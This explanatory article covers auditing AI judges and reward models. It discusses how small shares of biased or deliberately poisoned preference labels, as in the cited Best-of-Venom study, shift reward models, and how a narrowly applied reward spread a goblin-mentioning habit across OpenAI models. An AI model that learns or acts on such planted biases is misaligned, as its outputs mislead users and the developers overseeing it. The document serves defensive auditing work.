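The 400 changed labels are only 0.4% of the dataset, but Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that similar shares can change a reward model considerably. They trained reward models on about 71,600 preference pairs plus a small number that favoured one format, either lists or bold text. They tested each model on 200 pairs of responses that were identical except for that format. An unbiased model would prefer the formatted response about 50% of the time.

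| Share of biased pairs added | Preferred the list | Preferred bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not reported |

The responses in each test pair differed only in format, so even a slight preference for one format could decide the result. In ordinary pairs, differences in quality might outweigh that preference. Zhang and colleagues had also removed every pair containing the format from the original data, so no labels contradicted the preference. In the medication data, some labels would contradict a preference for caution, since the cautious response still loses 100 of the 1,000 pairs.

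Labels that are wrong at random do much less harm. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in randomly selected pairs. To halve the average gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses, it had to swap 16% of the pairs for one model and 33% for another. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the ones in the table, which are for creating a new preference. But the contrast makes sense, because random errors largely cancel out instead of adding up as consistent ones do.

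*Best-of-Venom* (2024) is a closer comparison to a one-topic clause than format is, because it studied training data deliberately biased about one named entity at a time. Reward models trained on that data were about as accurate on ordinary preference pairs as the unbiased ones. Checking overall accuracy after training would therefore have given a developer no more warning than checking the judge's overall agreement beforehand.

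Opposite biases in two topics can cancel out across a dataset. If the labels favour longer answers about medication and shorter answers about recipes, the dataset as a whole may show no preference for length, but a model can still distinguish the two topics and learn both biases. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) makes this argument about features that differ between the chosen and rejected responses.

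Behavior that a model learns from one kind of prompt can also spread to others. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI applied the reward only under that personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the personality. Later training on the models' own outputs probably reinforced the habit.

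Such spread is not inevitable. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models on four behaviours, each under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation). Some behaviours appeared only under the training prompt, while others also appeared under different prompts. They tended to spread further when the training prompt kept the model close to its default state, as "You are a helpful assistant" does. These experiments varied the persona, not the topic, but if topics work the same way, a bias learned from ordinary questions about medication might well spread to other topics.

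None of these studies adds a clause about one topic to an otherwise fixed rubric, counts the verdicts that flip inside and outside that topic, and trains a model on the resulting labels. Weng and colleagues say their tests don't cover domain-specific exceptions. The 40% flip rate in the example is therefore an assumption, and nobody has shown that 400 such labels would change how a model answers questions about medication.

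### Whether the judge or a reader would stop it

The real flip rate could be much lower, since judges sometimes give the same verdict even when a criterion is reversed. At 10%, the medication clause would change 100 labels instead of 400 and produce about one flip in the validation sample instead of four. A clause that the judge often fails to apply therefore does less damage but is even harder to detect from the verdicts.

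Anyone can also find the clause by reading the rubric. For a rubric of about a page, reading is quicker and more reliable than any of the sampling above, and it shows the auditor which topic to sample. It is less reliable for a benchmark like the one by Sharma and colleagues, which has more than 2,500 criteria in total, and it isn't possible when a team receives preference labels from someone else without the rubric.

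A reviewer can tell what a clause requires by reading it, but not how many verdicts it changes or whether similar topics get the same treatment. For example, a reviewer would probably approve the coffee clause unless they happened to wonder whether tea is treated the same way.

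## Auditing a judge by changing one part of its prompt

In a counterfactual perturbation audit, the auditor changes one part of the judge's prompt, keeps the judged items the same, and counts how many verdicts change and in which direction. A reviewer can't tell this by reading the rubric. The auditor doesn't need human labels.

Some tests with similar names change the judged text and keep the prompt fixed. Suppose a judge prefers a 100-word answer to a 300-word one. Such a test might pad the short answer with repetition and check whether the verdict changes, which tests how the judge and its prompt together treat length. An audit would leave both answers alone and delete "Prefer concise answers" from the rubric to measure how much that sentence contributes to the verdict.

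### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of the items the judge will label. Fix the order of the responses, the model version and the settings.
2. Run the old prompt twice and count the verdicts that differ. This gives the flip rate on identical reruns.
3. Run the edited prompt twice as well, since an edit can make a judge noisier or steadier.
4. Compare one run of the old prompt with one run of the edited prompt, count the flips, and subtract the average number of flips on reruns.
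5. Count the flips in each direction and test whether they split evenly.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 within each topic and for each type of response, such as confident or hedged answers.
7. Make a deliberate change to the standard and check that the verdicts move as they should.

More reruns give a better baseline, but they may not change the overall result much. When Weng and colleagues used six reruns instead of three, their pooled excess flip rates changed by at most 0.8 percentage points. They recommend six reruns when the auditor wants to identify which individual items are unstable.

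The auditor should also record which replies the program couldn't read and what it did with them. Yang and colleagues count this record as part of a judge's reliability, along with accuracy and bias.

### An example with 200 pairs

Suppose a developer edits a rubric and tests the change on 200 pairs of answers. Rerunning either prompt unchanged flips 4 verdicts (2%), and switching from the old prompt to the edited one flips 18 (9%). The excess flip rate is 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.5 to 11.5 if the reruns and the edit flip different pairs.

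Of the 18 flips, 16 go from the longer answer to the shorter one. If flips were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 16 going toward the shorter answer would be

(153 + 18 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁸ = 0.00066

The three numbers in the bracket count the ways to get exactly 16, 17 and 18 flips in the observed direction. A two-sided sign test doubles the result, because 16 flips toward the longer answer would have been just as surprising. This gives a p-value of about 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

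The two results measure different things. If the 18 flips had split nine each way, the excess would still be 7 points, but the judge would choose the shorter answer as often as before. Instead, it chooses the shorter answer in 14 more pairs. Over 100,000 pairs, the same rate would give the shorter answer about 7,000 more wins.

The sign test is fair only if the auditor compares one run of the old prompt with one run of the edited prompt. If the edit has no effect, an unusual verdict is then equally likely to appear in either run, so flips in the two directions balance. Weng and colleagues instead used the majority verdict from three old runs, which will nearly always be the usual verdict. For a judge that gives an unusual verdict 10% of the time, flips toward that verdict would then be almost four times as common as flips away from it, even if the edit did nothing.

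The number of items an auditor needs depends on the smallest effect that matters. Weng and colleagues calculate that, when reruns of the same prompt flip 5% of verdicts, an auditor needs about 185 items for an 80% chance of detecting that a changed prompt flips 5 percentage points more, and 477 items to detect a difference of 3 points. They assume the rerun rate is known. If the auditor has to estimate it from a single rerun of the same items, the 185 could rise to about 430.

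### Testing many topics

Suppose the auditor runs the sign test separately on 20 topics and treats any p-value below 0.05 as a finding. Even if the edit has no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 topics, the threshold becomes 0.0025. Six flips in the same direction are enough for a single test, but each topic now needs ten. The 18 flips in the example average less than one per topic, so the test would miss almost any bias that isn't concentrated in one topic.

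The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 20, the second with 2 × 0.05 ÷ 20, and so on. The auditor then reports every topic up to the last one whose p-value falls below its threshold. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported topics, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

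Auditing in two stages often works better for rare topics. The auditor uses the first sample only to choose a suspicious topic, then draws perhaps 100 new pairs about it and runs one test at the ordinary threshold. The pairs must be new because the auditor chose the topic for its unusual result in the first sample. The number of tests also grows with the number of response types, so checking 20 topics for length, confidence and formatting takes 60 tests.

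### Checking that the judge reads the rubric

A judge can show no excess flips because it ignores the rubric, so an audit also has to rule this out. One check is to switch from a strict policy to a lenient one. The four cheaper judges that Weng and colleagues tested also passed this check in new settings. The switch changed between 24.7% and 71.3% of verdicts on ATBench, a further set of agent trajectories, and between 45.3% and 60.0% under a second safety policy. All of these changes were from UNSAFE to SAFE.

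A judge could easily pass this check by following only the instruction about doubtful cases while applying the criteria carelessly. A narrower check would change a criterion for which a program can calculate the correct verdict, such as a word limit. If the limit falls from 300 words to 100, every 150-word response should switch from passing to failing that criterion, and every 80-word response should still pass.

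### Turning the results into one score

Weng and colleagues used the Policy Invariance Score to rate GPT-5.6 Sol "Fragile". The score is 1 minus five times a weighted sum of the excess flip rate, the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go the wrong way, and the unreasonable share.

The researchers acknowledge that the weights reflect their own view of how much each failure matters. To test the ranking, they tried 2,000 random sets of weights, and GPT-5.4-mini came first in almost all of them. Its lead did not survive a change of policy:

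| Judge | Main policy | Main policy, later data | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.03–0.41 | 0.14–0.43 | 0.45–0.65 |

Gemini's score is a range because it depends on whether its unreadable replies count as flips. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from third place to first under the second policy. It also moved up a category, from "Unreliable" to "Fragile", when the researchers collected new data under the main policy.

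The score is a poor measure of the effect rewording has beyond noise. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 0.72 points under the main policy, but its excess flip rate of 3.5% accounts for only 0.07 of that. Nearly all the rest comes from its 43% unreasonable share, which isn't corrected for noise.

The researchers also report that judges differ by more than a factor of 20 (0.70 versus 0.03). That ratio depends on multiplying the sum by five, which they chose so that the worst result would be near zero. Multiplying by four would give about 0.76 and 0.22, a ratio of less than four.

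The Judge Card, a standard form for reporting these results, is more useful than the score. It has fields for the model version, the audit date, the policy, the output format, the number of reruns and the unreadable replies. It also lists the result for each type of rewrite separately, so a reader can ignore the combined score or recalculate it with other weights. The form records the direction of flips after the strict-to-lenient switch, but not after the other rewrites. A judge could have an excess close to zero on its card and still shift toward SAFE, as GPT-5.4-mini did when safe conditions came first.

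An optional part of the card breaks the excess flip rate down by type of risk. GPT-5.4-mini was most sensitive on operational and ethical risks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on privacy and operational risks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on unauthorised access. Some of these categories may have only 15 items, or 45 comparisons across the three equivalent rewrites, so a single flip moves the rate by about two percentage points.

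### Whether different judges flip on the same items

Weng and colleagues found that rewording flipped different items for different judges, so an auditor can't assume that results from one judge apply to another. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items that both judges flip divided by the number that at least one flips. If two judges flip 20 items each and share 5, the index is 5 ÷ 35 = 0.14. The measured index was below 0.20 for every pair of judges and below 0.05 for two pairs.

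The researchers describe this as near-zero overlap, but some overlap would occur by chance. Two judges that each flip a random 20% of items would have an index of about 0.11, so a value just under 0.20 could mean that some items are fragile for both. The flips also include random noise, which lowers the overlap. Still, most of the flipped items differ between judges, so an auditor can't use one judge to find the fragile items for another.

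Low overlap also suggests that a panel could help against rewording, since a majority of three changes only if at least two judges flip. If the judges flip independently, the chance of this is at most 3 × u², where u is their average flip rate on clear items. Weng and colleagues get 0.37 from this formula and call the bound uninformative, but the value they use for u is the unreasonable share (about 0.35), which is a share of flips and not a flip rate. Adding the rerun rates back to the excess on clear items suggests flip rates of about 4% to 10%. At 8%, the bound would be about 2%. As the drift experiment showed, though, a panel gives little protection against a biased rubric that its members share.

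### Separating the prompt's effect from the item's

A count of flipped verdicts weights all items equally, although a prompt edit can flip a borderline item more easily than a clear one. Two studies use statistical models to account for this difference.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrow a method that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They gave seven judges four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Their model gives each judged text a hidden quality θ that is the same under all four versions, while each version has its own strictness:

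probability of scoring at least k = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here β is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring k or more, and α is how sharply the judge separates good texts from bad ones. Suppose α is 2 and β is 0.5 for a score of 4. A text with a quality of 1 then has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If the typos raise β to 1, that chance falls to 50%.

To measure consistency, the researchers calculate how much quality varies among texts with the same score in each of the four versions. They divide the standard deviation of these four values by their mean, and accept results up to 0.10. They also require that at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflect real differences between texts. No judge met both standards on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, the consistency figure was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini.

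More detailed instructions often helped. For the naturalness of chat responses, GPT-4o's figure improved from 0.28 to 0.10 with a detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when the judge also reasoned step by step. The researchers recommend both changes, but adding reasoning to the detailed prompt made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five chat criteria.

The consistency figure can miss a directional shift. Suppose typos raise every score by one point and no text was already at the top of the scale. Texts that shared a score before still share one, so the spread within each score is unchanged and the judge looks perfectly consistent. The shift would appear in the β values, so an auditor should compare those directly. None of the four versions is an identical rerun, so some of the inconsistency could be noise. The method covers only point scales. Choi and colleagues treat a fully paraphrased or reordered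 rubric as a new instrument that needs its own diagnosis.

The model in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* covers pairwise verdicts. It splits the log-odds that a judge prefers response A into the panel's preference on that item, the judge's own lean, the effect of a changed prompt on all judges, and its extra effect on that judge. From this it calculates a risk score for each item without using human labels. The score combines three signals: how uncertain the panel is, how poorly each judge's confidence fits the preferences of the others, and how much verdicts depend on changes such as a stricter rubric. The method converts each signal to a percentile and combines them as

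risk = 1 − [(1 − uncertainty) × (1 − mismatch) × (1 − sensitivity)]^(1/3)

An item at the 90th percentile on one signal and the 50th on the other two has a risk of 0.71, compared with a plain average of 0.63, so one high signal counts for more than it would in an average. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, the panel's majority was wrong on 34.3% of all pairs but 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the error rate fell from 23.0% to 6.2%. A developer with a limited budget could use the risk score to decide which verdicts a person should check.

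For an audit, the estimated effect of the prompt on all judges may be more useful than the risk score, which uses only the size of each change and ignores its direction. If the auditor always labels the shorter response A, this effect is an estimate of how far an edit shifts the whole panel toward shorter responses.

### What altering the judged text can add

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from the research organisation RAND that tests a judge on reformatted, paraphrased, lengthened and shortened responses, and on responses rewritten so that the correct verdict reverses. None of the four judges tested was reliable on every benchmark.

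They also conclude that formatting changes disturb judges more than paraphrases do. Their results on student essays, scored from 1 to 6, show why such tests need a repeat baseline. Average accuracy was 37.5% when the test was repeated with unchanged essays, between 35.0% and 52.5% after spacing changes, and 60.0% after paraphrasing, so the spacing changes did no clear harm. On a benchmark of requests that could threaten public safety, accuracy was 83.3% for unchanged responses and 57.5% for paraphrased ones, so paraphrasing may have had a real effect there. Most tests used ten items per judge, so one item changes a judge's result by ten percentage points.

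Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness*, altered responses from HealthBench and WildBench, two benchmarks with written criteria. Scores fell sharply as the researchers negated more sentences, but irrelevant additions often had to affect over 35% of sentences before the score dropped by 25%. The cause may be the rubric rather than the judge, since a rubric with no criterion about relevance provides no grounds for deducting points. Altering responses can therefore reveal what a rubric leaves out, whereas comparing two versions of the rubric would miss anything that both omit.

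### What an audit can miss

An audit tests only the edits that someone thought to make, so a judge whose verdicts stay the same under ten rewordings may still change them under an eleventh.

People also have to certify that two versions are equivalent before an auditor can call flipped verdicts mistakes. Weng and colleagues generated 750 rewrites for their second policy, and three annotators scored them on six dimensions, which took at least 13,500 ratings. The work grows with the length of the policy. People still have to check versions that are generated automatically. In one of the tests by Dev and colleagues, reviewers had to correct 14 of 16 generated transcripts. An auditor can count how many verdicts move toward shorter answers without this certification, but needs it to decide whether they should have moved.

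Results may not carry over from one collection of trajectories to another, even when the judge and the policy stay the same. GPT-5.4-mini had an excess flip rate of 3.2% on one of the two main collections and −2.9% on the other.

A rubric that was biased from the start is the hardest to audit, because there is no unbiased version to compare it with. The auditor can delete one clause at a time and measure the effect, which works if a single clause causes the bias. The auditor can also alter the judged text. If a judge prefers an answer after an editor has shortened it without removing information, then the judge and its rubric favour short answers, whatever the cause. Both methods depend on the auditor suspecting the right feature.

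### Whether an audit would have caught the drift edits

Some of these limits would not have applied to an audit of the edited rubrics from Ding and colleagues, which passed a benchmark but produced worse labels elsewhere. The auditor would have had both the original rubric and the edited version awaiting approval, and so wouldn't have needed to foresee the edits.

The main obstacle would have been choosing the right data. Qwen3-14B's agreement with the labels fell by 9.5 points on real-world questions and 27.9 points in the worst harmlessness setting, so at least those shares of its verdicts must have changed. In an audit of 200 pairs from each, we would expect at least 19 and 56 flips respectively. On the benchmark for the real-world setting, agreement moved by only 0.4 points, which could result from an average of less than one flip per 200 pairs, so an audit of the benchmark pairs alone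 might have found little. But an audit needs no labels, so a developer could have run it on conversations from the product where the judge would be used.

Careful annotators should also have refused to certify the two rubrics as equivalent, because the edits reweighted the criteria. The flips would then have shown a change of standard, and someone would have had to decide whether that change was wanted. If the auditor had tested length, the direction of the flips would have helped with that decision, because the published examples favour brief answers.

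An audit would be less likely to catch the same change if it happened gradually. If a developer compares each version of the rubric only with the previous one, ten revisions that each move 1% of verdicts toward shorter answers could all pass, even though together they could move 10%. The developer should therefore also compare every later version with the first.
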